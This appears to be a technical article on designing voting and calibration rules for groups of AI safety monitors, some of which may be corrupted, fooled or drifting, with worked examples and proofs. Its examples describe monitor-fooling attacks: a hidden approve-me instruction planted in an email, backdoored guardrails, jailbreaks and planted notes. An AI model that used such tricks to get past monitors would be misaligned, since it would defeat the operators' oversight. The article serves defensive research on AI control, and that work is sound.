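# Combining AI monitors when some are corrupted: what results on blockchain oracles predict

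## The question and the terms it needs

An AI monitor checks what another AI system writes or proposes to do, and returns a verdict or a score. It may be a small classifier, a language model acting as judge, a rule engine or a person. An operator who does not want to rely on a single monitor can run several on the same output, but then needs a rule for combining their verdicts into one decision. Programs on a blockchain face a similar problem when they combine outside data feeds, some of which may be corrupted, and researchers have given statistical guarantees for the combined result. It is not obvious how much of such a guarantee carries over to AI monitors.

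Suppose five monitors check an email that an AI agent wants to send. Three flag it as unsafe and two approve it. A trusted program called the gateway collects the verdicts and passes or blocks the email. An attacker controls one of the monitors, and the gateway has no information about which one. The same five verdicts could therefore mean that the honest monitors are split two to two, if the corrupted one flagged the email, or that they favor blocking by three to one, if it approved.

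It can make two errors. A miss lets an unsafe output through, and a false block stops a safe one. The gateway blocks once it has a certain number of flags, the blocking threshold m, and moving m makes one error rarer at the other's expense. Suppose each of the four honest monitors misses 10% of unsafe outputs and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, independently of the rest, while the corrupted one approves everything unsafe and flags everything safe. Binomial arithmetic then gives these rates:

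| Flags needed to block (m) | Unsafe outputs that pass | Safe outputs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 18.5% |
| 3 | 5.2% | 1.4% |
| 4 | 34.4% | 0.05% |
| 5 | 100% | under 0.001% |

At m = 1 the attacker can shut the system down, and at m = 5 the attacker can get anything approved. A majority rule seems the sensible choice, but the attacker still makes errors more common than they would be with five honest monitors, when the same rule would miss 0.9% and falsely block 0.1%. These figures also depend heavily on the assumption that the monitors err independently.

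Each monitor also trades misses against false blocks, since most return a score and someone has to choose the cut-off. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4 as an email filter and moved to a stricter way of setting the cut-off. Wrongly flagged legitimate emails fell from 4.0% to 0.8%, but missed phishing and spam rose from 6.2% to 12.5%. With GPT-4o, wrong flags fell from 1.5% to 0.1% and misses rose from 11.3% to 43.6%, because GPT-4o returned only ten distinct scores and left no finer cut-off to choose. Operators do act to reduce false blocks. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring dual-use work such as virology.

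### Four ways a monitor goes wrong

The most ordinary failure is an honest mistake, in which a monitor gets something wrong though nobody has tampered with it. For example, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) calibrates a toxicity classifier on comments from Wikipedia's talk pages so that it flags at most 10% of the harmless ones. The classifier caught 70% of the toxic comments. It missed a French insult comparing the effect of someone's speech to that of a rabbit's fart on oilcloth, and it wrongly flagged an Italian complaint about free encyclopedias.

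A fooled monitor also runs as intended, but someone has manipulated what it reads. The email in the example might contain a line of white text on a white background telling any AI that checks it to approve. (Where nothing turns on whether the cause was a trick or a slip, "fooled" does for both.)

A corrupted monitor, which computer scientists call Byzantine, may return any verdict and may coordinate with other corrupted monitors. The attacker may have broken into the server recently or tampered with the model long before, for instance by planting a backdoor. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an experiment in which backdoored guardrail models labelled toxic content safe 83.9% of the time.

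Drift is a change over time that makes old calibration wrong. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, produced it on purpose. Replacing the judge Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the sort of update a vendor can make without telling anyone, raised average scores by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Keeping the model but giving it a stricter scoring prompt lowered them by up to 0.15 for assistant replies and 0.23 for summaries. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, instead use "judge drift" for a fixed judge that loses its agreement with human raters because its inputs have changed.

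These differences determine which guarantees are possible. An operator can measure how often a monitor makes honest mistakes and calibrate for that rate. Drift makes the measured rate out of date, so operators usually keep adjusting, for instance with adaptive conformal inference, which moves the cut-off after each observed error. Measuring a corrupted monitor's error rate does not help, because the monitor can behave perfectly during calibration and badly afterwards. Theorems therefore assume that at most β of the K monitors are corrupted, where β is called the corruption budget.

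A theorem that holds whatever β of the monitors do also covers fooled monitors, as long as no more than β are fooled. An attack can exceed that limit because all five monitors read the same email, so one hidden instruction reaches all of them. If it fools three, a theorem with β = 1 gives no guarantee.

### The oracle problem

Blockchain developers faced the same difficulty with prices. A smart contract is a program that a blockchain runs automatically on many computers, all of which must reach the same result. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) explains that calls to the outside world return different answers at different times. The contract therefore cannot look up a price itself, because the computers would disagree. An oracle solves this by bringing the price onto the blockchain once, for all the computers to use. Each source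 that an oracle draws on is called a feed. If an oracle has only one feed, anyone who corrupts it can make the contract act on a false price. This single point of failure is called the oracle problem.

Park, Bastani and Kim (2022), in *ACon²*, work through an attack on a lending contract that takes ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, as collateral and lends two thirds of its value in dollars. At $400 per ether, 375 ether secure a loan of $100,000. The attacker first buys $2 million of ether on the exchange where the contract gets its price, which raises the price there to $1,733. The same 375 ether now secure a loan of $433,333. The attacker takes the loan, sells back the ether bought for $2 million, and keeps $333,333 more than the collateral should have secured.

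Every program in this story worked as written. The attacker fooled the feed by moving the market price, which the exchange then reported accurately. Fooling an oracle differs from corrupting it, as a small example in *The oracle problem and the future of DeFi* (Duley, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2023) shows. Two developers sign a contract that pays one of them according to the temperature in a city. A cheat can fool the oracle by tampering with the thermometer, or corrupt the oracle by bribing it. *Formalizing Oracle Trust Models for blockchain-based business applications* (2022) makes much the same distinction between data that are wrong at the source and an oracle that malfunctions or colludes. Duley and colleagues cite a count of 41 oracle manipulation attacks in 2022, which cost decentralised-finance services $403.2 million.

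*An Extended Pattern Collection for Blockchain-based Applications* (2025) describes the textbook remedy, which is to consult several oracles and let them vote, at a cost that grows with the number of oracles. Park and colleagues' method, ACon², goes beyond a vote by attaching an error rate to the combined price, even when an adversary manipulates up to β of the K feeds in any way, whether the feeds are fooled or corrupted.

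### Prediction sets and calibration

That error rate comes from conformal prediction, which turns a monitor's raw scores into a prediction set containing every label the monitor does not rule out. For a safe-or-unsafe question, the set may contain one label, both (in effect "can't tell") or neither. Coverage is how often the set contains the true label. The target coverage is 1−α, so α = 0.1 means a target of 90%.

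The simplest version, split conformal prediction, needs n labelled examples held out from the monitor's training. As Angelopoulos and Bates describe it, the method scores each example as one minus the probability that the monitor gave to the true label, so a high score means a bad error. It then sorts the scores from smallest to largest and sets q to the score in position (n+1)(1−α), rounded up. For a new output, it scores each possible label in the same way and keeps those that score no higher than q.

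With 19 examples and α = 0.1, the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so q is the second-largest score. If q is 0.62, the set keeps every label to which the monitor gives a probability of at least 0.38. An output that the monitor rates 90% likely to be unsafe gets the set {unsafe}, and one that it rates 55% unsafe and 45% safe gets both labels.

The 90% comes from ranking the new output's score for its true label, which nobody knows yet, among the other 19 scores. If nothing sets the new output apart from the old ones, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 20 places, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) explains. The set leaves out the true label only when the score lands in one of the top two places, which happens 2 times in 20. This doesn't depend on the monitor being accurate. A monitor that guesses at random also gets 90%, by returning both labels most of the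 time.

That argument assumes exchangeability, which means that reordering the old examples and the new one doesn't change their joint probability. The new example has "no special status", as *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) puts it. Drift breaks this assumption, and so does an attacker who rewrites an email twenty times until a monitor approves it, because that email is no longer drawn in the same way as the others. For mild violations, Bista and colleagues give a looser bound. If the distribution of legitimate emails shifts so that no event's probability changes by more than ε, the bound on wrong flags rises from α to α + ε. After any update to the scoring model, they would collect fresh examples and calibrate again.

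For a safety monitor, coverage over all outputs is the wrong thing to promise. If 5% of outputs are unsafe, a monitor that calls everything safe has 95% coverage. The operator needs a bound on misses among unsafe outputs, and so has to calibrate on unsafe examples alone. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, do this for a monitor that raises an alarm when a safety score drops below a cut-off. They choose the lowest cut-off at which the miss rate R observed on n unsafe examples satisfies

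n/(n+1) × R + 1/(n+1) ≤ α.

The true miss rate then stays at or below α, averaged over possible calibration sets. Even with no observed misses, the formula requires at least 9 unsafe examples to guarantee a miss rate of at most 10%, and 99 to guarantee at most 1%. The guarantee held in Schirmer and colleagues' tests on mathematical reasoning, but low miss rates came with many false alarms. They knew of no earlier tool for monitoring language models that guaranteed a miss rate.

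### Fault tolerance for AI

Calibration deals with one monitor at a time and assumes that it is honest. The opposite assumption, that any model may fail or deceive, comes from Byzantine fault tolerance, a family of methods that keep a network of computers working when some of them break down or lie. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, April 2025) proposes applying these methods to AI safety. John deVadoss sits on the board of the Global Blockchain Business Council, and Matthias Artzt is a lawyer at Deutsche Bank. *AI safety*, a companion article for lawyers by Artzt and deVadoss, reviews refusals, guardrails and formal verification and finds each inadequate for making a single model safe. The two propose having several peer models handle the same request and letting the majority override a faulty or malicious one. The models should differ in architecture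 and training data and ideally come from different vendors.

The idea requires heavy redundancy, since the classical rule that deVadoss and Artzt adopt runs 3f + 1 copies to survive f faults. They acknowledge that requiring three of five modules to flag a hazard reduces false alarms but can miss a danger that only one specialised module detects, while acting on a single flag lets one faulty module trigger needless action. A single design flaw that makes more than f modules fail at once also voids the guarantee. They cite the Space Shuttle, whose four primary computers ran the same software and so shared its bugs. A fifth computer carried independently written software as a backup. Experiments would have to show whether language models from different vendors differ enough to serve the same purpose.

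One of their suggestions for future work is to weight each vote by the model's own stated confidence. This fits poorly with the definition of a corrupted monitor, because a corrupted model can state whatever confidence it likes. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) raises this objection to schemes that trust such reports. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) did get good results from confidence-weighted voting with 85.7% of its agents faulty, but no vote among interchangeable agents could tolerate that share if the faulty ones also forged their confidence.

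The proposal supplies a structure with no error rate, and calibration supplies an error rate for one monitor. Together they don't determine the group's error rate, which also depends on how often the monitors miss the same outputs. Suppose calibration has shown that each of the four honest monitors in the five-monitor example misses 10% of unsafe outputs. The 5.2% in the table assumes that they miss independently. If all four miss the same tenth, the group misses 10%. If two miss one tenth of unsafe outputs and the other two miss a different tenth, then only two monitors flag each output in that combined fifth. The majority rule passes all of those outputs, so the group misses 20%, twice the rate of any honest monitor alone.

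An operator has K monitors, and an attacker controls at most β of them. Each honest monitor fails to flag an unsafe output with probability at most α, and the gateway blocks an output when at least m monitors flag it. What is the smallest bound on the probability that an unsafe output passes, whatever the corrupted monitors return and however the honest monitors' mistakes coincide? How many safe outputs must the gateway block to achieve that bound?

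## Theorems on votes with corrupted members

Computer scientists first studied corrupted voters without using probabilities. They assumed that an honest party always does its job and a corrupted one may do anything, and asked how many corrupted parties a group can tolerate. Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), imagine generals who are camped around a city and communicate only by messenger. A commander sends the lieutenants an order to attack or retreat. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent.

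Three generals can't guarantee that the loyal ones will agree on an order if one is a traitor. Suppose Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, while Lieutenant 2 claims to have heard "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 can't tell which. Loyal lieutenants have to obey a loyal commander, so Lieutenant 1 must attack whenever the commander tells him to, whatever Lieutenant 2 claims. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat whenever the commander tells him to. A treacherous commander can therefore split them by telling one to attack and the other to retreat.

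Four generals, a commander and three lieutenants, can agree on an order despite one traitor. The lieutenants tell each other what they heard, and each follows the majority. If one lieutenant lies, two true reports outvote the false one. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants end up with the same three reports and so make the same choice. In general, K parties can tolerate β traitors only if K is at least 3β + 1. The proof reduces every case to three generals. If 3β generals could tolerate β traitors, three generals could each simulate a third of them and so tolerate one traitor, which is impossible. Agreeing on an attack time only to within ten minutes is just as hard. Signatures help because a lieutenant can expose a lie by showing the order that the commander signed. With unforgeable signatures, Lamport and colleagues solve the problem for any number of traitors.

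### One trusted gateway

Combining the votes of the five monitors that check an email is easier than the generals' problem because all five report to one gateway, which applies one rule. There are therefore no conflicting versions of the vote to reconcile.

We assume for now that honest monitors are always right. If one of three monitors is corrupted, an unsafe output gets at least two flags, from the honest monitors, and a safe output gets at most one, from the corrupted monitor. A gateway that blocks outputs with two or more flags is therefore always right. With only two monitors, one of them corrupted, no rule is always right, because one flag and one approval could mean either that the honest monitor caught an unsafe output or that the corrupted monitor flagged a safe one.

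For any K, an unsafe output draws at least K − β flags and a safe one at most β. The blocking threshold has to lie between them:

β < m ≤ K − β.

Such an m exists only if K is at least 2β + 1. *Separating Agreement from Execution for Byzantine Fault Tolerant Services* (Yin, Martin and colleagues, 2003) describes a replicated service that uses the same lower requirement. The service separates the machines that agree on the order of requests from those that carry the requests out, so the second group can tolerate faults in up to half its members, compared with a third in earlier designs. An operator with a trusted gateway therefore needs fewer than the 3f + 1 copies in deVadoss and Artzt's proposal for AI safety. Three monitors can tolerate one corrupted member, provided that nobody corrupts the gateway.

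The saving also depends on the question. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, sorts checks by the theorem that covers them, which for a plain count gives these numbers:

| What the monitors check | Example | Monitors needed |
|---|---|---|
| Something a single monitor can prove | A signed order names a different payee | β + 1 |
| A fact that every honest monitor gets right | Payee and amount match the order | 2β + 1 |
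| A judgement on which honest monitors may differ | Is this email appropriate? | 3β + 1 |

The minimum of 3β + 1 monitors also applies when an agent can show different versions of its action to different monitors. In both cases, two groups of approvers might back conflicting outcomes, and the only protection is that any two such groups share an honest member. Since β of the K monitors may never answer, the vote can't require more than K − β approvals. Two groups of that size share at least K − 2β members. This overlap must exceed β to guarantee an honest member, so K must be at least 3β + 1. Many tasks people want AI monitors to do, such as deciding whether a reply is harmful, look more like judgements than like matching an amount to an order.

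### Scores and intervals

Price feeds and most AI judges return numbers. Averaging those numbers is a bad idea because a single corrupted one can distort the result. If two feeds report ether at $400 and $401 while a third reports $1,733, the manipulated price from the lending attack, the average is $845 and the median is $401.

Statisticians compare such methods by their breakdown point, the smallest share of the inputs that an attacker must control to push the result as far as they like. For an average of K numbers it is 1/K, since one extreme value is enough. For the median it is about one half. If at most β of K = 2β + 1 values are corrupted, the median and the β values below it include at least one honest value, and so do the median and the β values above it. The median therefore lies between two honest values or equals one. Lamport and colleagues listed the median as a natural alternative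 to a majority vote when the values can be ordered.

This rules out absurd results, but an attacker can still decide close calls. If two honest judges rate an email's danger at 0.3 and 0.8 and the gateway blocks at 0.5, a corrupted third judge can get the email allowed by reporting 0.3 or blocked by reporting 0.8. With an odd number of judges, a median with a cut-off is equivalent to a majority vote, because the median reaches 0.5 exactly when more than half of the scores do.

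In *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990), each sensor reports an interval instead of a single number, and an honest sensor's interval always contains the true value. If at most β of the K sensors are faulty, the true value must lie in at least K − β intervals. Marzullo's algorithm returns the range from the smallest to the largest value that lies in that many intervals. Suppose three feeds report $398 to $402, $400 to $405, and $1,700 to $1,760. With β = 1, a price must lie in at least two intervals, so the algorithm returns $400 to $402. The third interval doesn't overlap that range, so its feed must be wrong and the gateway can drop it. When every interval is a single point, the method gives the same answer as a majority vote among 2β + 1 or more sensors.

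A corrupted sensor can also report an interval so wide that it overlaps all the others. Suppose two honest feeds report $390 to $401 and $400 to $410, and the corrupted one reports $0 to $10,000. Every price from $390 to $410 now lies in at least two intervals, so the result is wider than either honest interval. Marzullo proves that when K is at least 3β + 1, the result is never wider than some honest sensor's interval. Precision therefore requires the larger number of sensors, even when a trusted program combines the intervals. A corrupted AI monitor could do the equivalent by answering "safe or unsafe" every time.

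ACon², the method for price oracles, applies the same idea to prediction sets. Its consensus set keeps the values that enough of the individual sets contain. In Marzullo's model an honest sensor never excludes the true value, but a calibrated prediction set excludes it with probability up to α, and several honest sets may exclude it at once.

### Monitors that fail together

A limit of β corrupted monitors treats every group of β monitors alike. But an attacker who breaks into one server can often break into others that run the same software or have the same administrator. *Byzantine Quorum Systems* (Malkhi and Reiter, 1997) therefore replaces the limit with a list of sets of servers that may fail together, called a fail-prone system. It assumes that on any occasion all the faulty servers lie inside one of these sets. A limit of β faulty servers is the special case in which the list contains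 every set of β servers.

Suppose three of five monitors run on the same base model, A, while the other two run on models B and C. A rule based only on the number of failures would have to allow for three, and surviving any three failures takes seven monitors. A list of monitors that could fail together has only three entries: the trio on A, the monitor on B, and the monitor on C. The gateway can then pass an email as soon as its approvers don't all belong to one entry. One approval from the trio and one from B are enough, but three from the trio are not. If the trio fails on a safe email, the monitors on B and C can still approve it.

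Zanolini calls this the kernel rule. A rule is *safe* if the gateway never passes an unsafe output under it, and *live* if the gateway never blocks a safe one. For checkable facts, the kernel rule is both safe and live if no two entries together contain every monitor. If two entries do, no rule is both, by the same argument that ruled out a pair of monitors. Suppose entries F and G together contain every monitor, and the monitors in F flag an output that all the others approve. The output might be safe and wrongly flagged by F, or unsafe and wrongly approved by the others, which all belong to G. The votes are the same in both cases, so no rule can always decide correctly. If B and C turn out to draw on the same database, and the operator adds the pair to the list, the pair and the trio cover all five monitors, so no rule is both safe and live.

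In this example, giving B and C larger weights than the trio's members would have worked too. The following example from Zanolini shows that weights are not always enough. An agent pays suppliers' invoices, and nine monitors check each payment. Each monitor runs one of three model families and reads one of three evidence sources, meaning records against which it can check the payment. The attacker has a jailbreak that works on one family and can also forge one source. If the jailbreak works on family A and the forgery is the invoice email, the votes on a fraudulent payment look like this:

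| | Invoice email | Company's vendor record | Supplier's portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | approves | approves | approves |
| Family B | approves | flags | flags |
| Family C | approves | flags | flags |

Five of nine monitors approve, so a majority vote pays the attacker. The fail-prone system consists of nine crosses, each made of one row and one column. Two crosses cover at most two rows and two columns, so at least one monitor always lies outside both, and the kernel rule works. Under this rule, the gateway rejects the attacker's payment because the five approvals form a single cross. If the same attack makes those five monitors flag a correct payment, the gateway still pays, because the other four form a two-by-two block, which no cross contains. Three approvals are enough if they come from three different families on three different sources.

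No choice of weights achieves this. Each monitor belongs to five of the nine crosses, so the average cross holds five ninths of the total weight, and at least one cross holds five ninths or more. To stop a fraud that this cross approves, the gateway must require more than five ninths of the weight. But when the same cross flags a correct payment, the other four monitors hold at most four ninths and can't reach the threshold. On a four-by-four grid, a cross has only seven of the sixteen monitors, so requiring eight approvals is both safe and live. A rule that accounts for which monitors can be corrupted together is worth the trouble when a single attack can corrupt half the monitors or more.

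### Fooled into approving, fooled into blocking

A fail-prone system assumes that if an attacker can fool a monitor into approving, the attacker can also fool it into blocking, and vice versa. This is often too pessimistic for AI monitors. In Zanolini's attacks on payment monitors, only monitors that read a tampered source reliably approved frauds, but a note in the agent's justification could persuade monitors to block payments regardless of which source they read.

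Zanolini therefore keeps two lists. The first contains the sets of monitors that an attacker can fool into approving an unsafe output, and the second contains the sets that an attacker can fool into blocking a safe one. Corrupted monitors count toward the sets in both lists. For checkable facts, a safe and live rule exists exactly when no set from the first list, combined with a set from the second, contains every monitor. This "cross-cover condition" is weaker than merging the lists and requiring that no two sets together contain every monitor. The condition is known from earlier work on replicated logs. Zanolini applies it to single approvals and works out which rules satisfy it.

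In one example, three monitors each read a different source. A language model reads the invoice, one rule engine compares the payment with the vendor record, and another compares it with the portal. Forging a source fools only the monitor that reads it, and a planted note can persuade only the language model. Any single attack therefore leaves two monitors unaffected, so requiring two approvals is both safe and live.

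If a second language model replaces the portal's rule engine, one planted note can make both models block a correct payment, so that only the remaining rule engine approves it. If someone instead forges the vendor record, the rule engine alone approves a fraudulent payment. Even if the two attacks never happen together, the gateway must apply the same rule to both, because it receives the same three votes each time. A rule to pay lets the fraud through, while a rule to refuse lets the note stop every payment that carries it.

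For plain counts, let b be the number of corrupted monitors, a the number of honest ones that an attacker can fool only into approving, and r the number that an attacker can fool only into blocking. An unsafe output then gets at most a + b approvals, and a safe one gets at least K − r − b. A threshold fits between them if

K ≥ a + r + 2b + 1.

When a = r = 0, this is the familiar 2β + 1. When a = 1, r = 2 and no monitors are corrupted, four monitors are enough and two approvals suffice. With a single list, we would have to assume that any two monitors can fail in either direction, which would require five monitors.

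Weighted votes can fail here as well. Suppose four model families each monitor the same three sources, with one monitor for each pair of family and source. An attacker can forge any one source to get a fraud approved, and a planted note can persuade any three families to block a legitimate payment. Four approvals from the readers of one source must then not release a payment, while three approvals from one family across the three sources must. No weights can satisfy both requirements, because the readers of one source hold a third of the total weight on average, while the monitors from one family hold only a quarter. Requiring approvals from at least two different sources satisfies both.

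That rule is the most permissive safe one, and an operator needs only the approving list to write it. If the blocking list is incomplete, the gateway may block some correct payments, but this lets no fraud through. The strictest live rule passes an output only if every monitor outside some set on the blocking list approves. It requires only the blocking list, and errors in the approving list can make it unsafe. Zanolini advises building the rule from whichever list the operator knows better. For the payment monitors that was the approving list, since it followed from which monitor read what, while the blocking list depended on how persuasive the next note would be.

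The theorem takes both lists as given, but an attacker who finds a new jailbreak adds a set to one of them without the operator knowing. The theorem also covers only whether an action matches the request and the records, so a payment that a hacked employee requests in proper form passes every check.

### Budgets for honest mistakes

In the results so far, honest monitors err only when someone fools them. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) starts from a case with no attacker. Several AI validators review a request to give a deployment account write access to a production system. Each one authenticates, votes once and on time, and follows the protocol. They approve the change, and it breaks the isolation that the system depends on. He and Yu set two limits on such honest mistakes. At most e honest monitors endorse the same invalid action. At most u honest votes are unusable on a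 valid action, because the monitor wrongly rejects it, abstains, times out or returns something the gateway can't interpret.

Their rule counts approvals. Let q be the number of approvals an action needs, so that q = K − m + 1 if every monitor that doesn't approve counts as a flag. The theorems give three conditions:

| Requirement | Condition | Why |
|---|---|---|
| No invalid action passes | q > β + e | At most β corrupted and e mistaken monitors approve it |
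| No two conflicting actions pass for the same request | 2q − K > β | Any two groups of q approvers share at least 2q − K members, and one must be honest |
| Valid actions pass | q ≤ K − β − u | Corrupted monitors may withhold their votes, and u honest votes are unusable |

Some q meets all three if K > 2β + e + u and K > 3β + 2u. With one corrupted monitor, e = 2 and u = 1, six monitors are enough, and the gateway must require exactly four approvals. If the operator instead treated the two mistaken endorsers as fully corrupted, the classical bound would require ten monitors.

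The inequality K > 2β + e + u is Zanolini's threshold form with e in place of a and u in place of r. The paper by He and Yu derives it from honest mistakes rather than attacks, but the counting is the same. The requirement K > 3β + 2u matters only where conflicting approvals could form, so a single gateway that sends every monitor the same copy of one action doesn't need it.

Unlike the older theorems, this one includes probabilities. He and Yu define e and u as limits that honest monitors exceed with probability at most δ and ε, respectively. All three requirements then hold with probability at least 1 − δ − ε. These limits should cover every action in the stated workload, because an average over typical cases isn't enough if an attacker can choose the rare case that most monitors get wrong.

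Measuring how often pairs of monitors err together isn't enough to estimate e. Suppose each of three monitors is wrong half the time, and any two of them err independently. If all three err independently, they are all wrong one time in eight. But if the number of wrong monitors is always odd, all three are wrong one time in four, even though the error rates for each monitor and each pair are the same. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026), an earlier design for approving changes to cloud systems, estimates correlations between pairs of validators from past decisions. Such estimates can warn an operator of trouble, but they don't determine e.

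He and Yu also prove that some assumption of this kind is necessary. If nothing limits how often honest monitors are wrong together, any rule based only on counted votes can approve an invalid action with certainty, because a valid action and an invalid one can receive the same signatures. If there are enough copies of one model to approve an action by themselves, the chance of an unsafe approval is at least the chance that a single event misleads them all, and adding more copies doesn't lower this minimum.

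### One cause behind many votes

*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, September 2026) counts the causes of mistaken votes rather than the votes themselves. It defines the structural cut as the smallest number of underlying faults that could affect enough monitors to approve an action. Suppose an action needs approval from three of five monitors, and three of the five read the same stale telemetry. That one fault affects enough monitors to approve the action, so the structural cut is 1.

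One theorem is that a single cause can leave the cut at 1 for a quorum of any size, because a fault that reaches every monitor reaches every group that can approve. Size alone therefore doesn't guarantee a higher cut, though many large quorums don't depend on one source. A more practical result is that adding monitors never raises the cut if the required number of approvals stays the same, because the original group can still approve by itself. To raise the cut, the operator has to replace monitors that share a cause or require more approvals. If m, the number of flags that blocks an output, stays fixed, each new monitor raises the number of approvals needed by one, but it may also wrongly flag a safe output.

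Adding voters who share a bad source can make a majority vote more likely to approve an unsafe action. Suppose a corrupted feed misleads each monitor that reads it 94% of the time, independently of the others. A single monitor approves the unsafe action 94% of the time, a majority of three 99% of the time, and a majority of seven 99.96%. When each monitor is more likely to be wrong than right, adding monitors makes a wrong majority more likely. In He and Yu's simulation of a two-out-of-three vote, three different models reading the same faulty evidence passed 96.8% of unsafe actions, while three copies of one model reading separate evidence passed 6.7%. He and Yu programmed these failure rates themselves, so the simulation illustrates the arithmetic but doesn't show how real models behave. They have published a benchmark of 120 tasks to test that.

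A high threshold doesn't make a rule live, meaning able to approve correct payments during an attack, and counting causes doesn't work on the three-by-three grid. The attacker there uses two causes, a jailbreak and a forgery, so a gateway that only counts causes would, to be safe, have to require a set of approvers that no two causes could corrupt entirely. But the four monitors that survive an attack on a correct payment belong to two model families. Two jailbreaks could have corrupted all four, so the gateway would block the payment. As Zanolini points out, the rule has to account for which causes can occur together.

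### Error rates and drift

The theorems do not determine the error rate. For five monitors with one corrupted, the counting rule β < m ≤ K − β allows thresholds of 2, 3 and 4 but does not rank them. In the opening example, however, a threshold of 2 blocked 18.5% of safe outputs, and a threshold of 4 let through 34.4% of unsafe ones.

He and Yu's budget e can absorb such errors, but only if the operator knows how they coincide. Here is how often four honest monitors exceed a given budget when each misses 10% of unsafe outputs:

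| How the misses coincide | More than 1 monitor misses | More than 2 miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 5.2% | 0.4% |
| All four miss the same tenth | 10% | 10% |
| Two miss one tenth, the other two a different tenth | 20% | 0% |

If the monitors miss in two pairs, setting e = 2 removes the misses. The gateway must then require four approvals, so two flags block an output. The corrupted monitor can therefore stop a safe output whenever one honest monitor raises a false alarm. If all four honest monitors miss the same tenth, no usable value of e helps, because the votes on those outputs are unanimous and wrong.

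The structural results don't fill this gap. He and Yu state that a cut of any size does not give the probability that the action is safe, because monitors with separate sources can still make the same mistake by coincidence. The cut is also only as reliable as the record of which monitor depends on what, and someone can forge that record.

Drift is even harder for these theorems to handle, because they don't model time. A fail-prone system or a budget describes the monitors as they were when someone last tested them. In their July paper, He and Yu deal with this by having the measured budgets expire, typically after 30 days. The operator withdraws them sooner if a model's weights, its tools or the documents it draws on change. Until someone measures the budgets again, the gateway uses a stricter threshold or refers decisions to a person. This is sensible, but the 30 days don't follow from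 any theorem about how fast budgets go out of date. And if a vendor swaps the model behind a judge without saying so, the operator may rely on the old budgets until they expire.

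## Theorems on coverage when conditions drift

Unlike the theorems on votes, some theorems about conformal prediction allow for drift. The best known holds for any sequence of outputs, even one an attacker chooses, but it limits only the average error over time.

To see how drift breaks ordinary calibration, suppose the second-largest score among a monitor's 19 calibration examples is 0.08. At α = 0.1, the prediction set then keeps only labels to which the monitor gives a probability of at least 0.92. The vendor updates the model, and on three in ten outputs the new version gives the true label a probability of 0.85, where the old version gave it 0.97. The monitor still ranks the right label first, so its accuracy hasn't changed. But 0.85 is below the cut-off, so the prediction sets for those outputs are empty, and coverage falls from 90% to about 60%. The ranking argument no longer applies,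 because it assumes that the new scores come from the same distribution as the 19 old ones.

This happens with real models. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) calibrated language models on one dataset of network traffic and then had them classify traffic from another. Gemma-2 9B and LLaMA-3 8B still classified 77% to 78% of the new traffic correctly, but their coverage fell to zero, against a target of 90%. According to *Continual Calibration* (2026), coverage can also collapse before accuracy when developers keep fine-tuning a model. The low-effort remedy is to keep a small labelled set for each task and refit the cut-off after every update.

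Drift can also make a system too cautious. *Green SARC* (2026), a paper on limiting the cost of AI agents, calibrated a bound on short conversations and applied it to long ones. Coverage rose to 98.8% against a 90% target, and the system rejected work it should have accepted.

### Adaptive conformal inference

An operator who hears of a vendor's update can calibrate again. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, give a method that works without knowing when or how conditions changed. The target α stays fixed, but the method builds each prediction set at a working level α(t), which moves after every output. Let err(t) be 1 if the set at step t left out the true label (a miss) and 0 if it contained it (a hit). The update is

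α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)),

where γ is the step size. A miss lowers the working level, which makes the next set larger, and a hit raises the level a little. With α = 0.1, a miss moves the level nine times as far as a hit, so the movements cancel out when one output in ten is a miss.

Here are six steps with α = 0.1 and a large step size, γ = 0.05:

| Step t | Working level α(t) | Outcome | Next level α(t+1) |
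|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | hit | 0.105 |
| 2 | 0.105 | hit | 0.110 |
| 3 | 0.110 | miss | 0.065 |
| 4 | 0.065 | miss | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.020 | miss | −0.025 |
| 6 | −0.025 | hit | −0.020 |

The hit at step 6 was certain. A negative level asks for more than 100% coverage, so the set has to contain every label. The monitor answers "safe or unsafe", and goes on doing so through step 10, by which time the level has climbed back to zero. (Each update needs the true label of the output just checked, which operators of safety monitors often don't have.)

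The proof of the guarantee is short. No step moves the level by more than γ. Once the level is below 0, the set contains every label, so the next outcome is a hit and the level rises. Once it is above 1, the set is empty, so the next outcome is a miss and the level falls. The level therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T steps gives

α(T+1) = α(1) + γ × (αT − number of misses).

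Dividing by γT and rearranging, the average error minus α equals (α(1) − α(T+1)) / (γT). Since α(T+1) lies between −γ and 1 + γ, the numerator can't be larger in size than max(α₁, 1−α₁) + γ, where α₁ is the starting level α(1). So

|average error − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1−α₁) + γ) / (γT).

Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 in their experiments. With that value and α₁ = 0.1, the bound is 181/T, so the average error rate over the first 18,100 outputs must be between 9% and 11%. The bound holds however good the model is and wherever the outputs come from.

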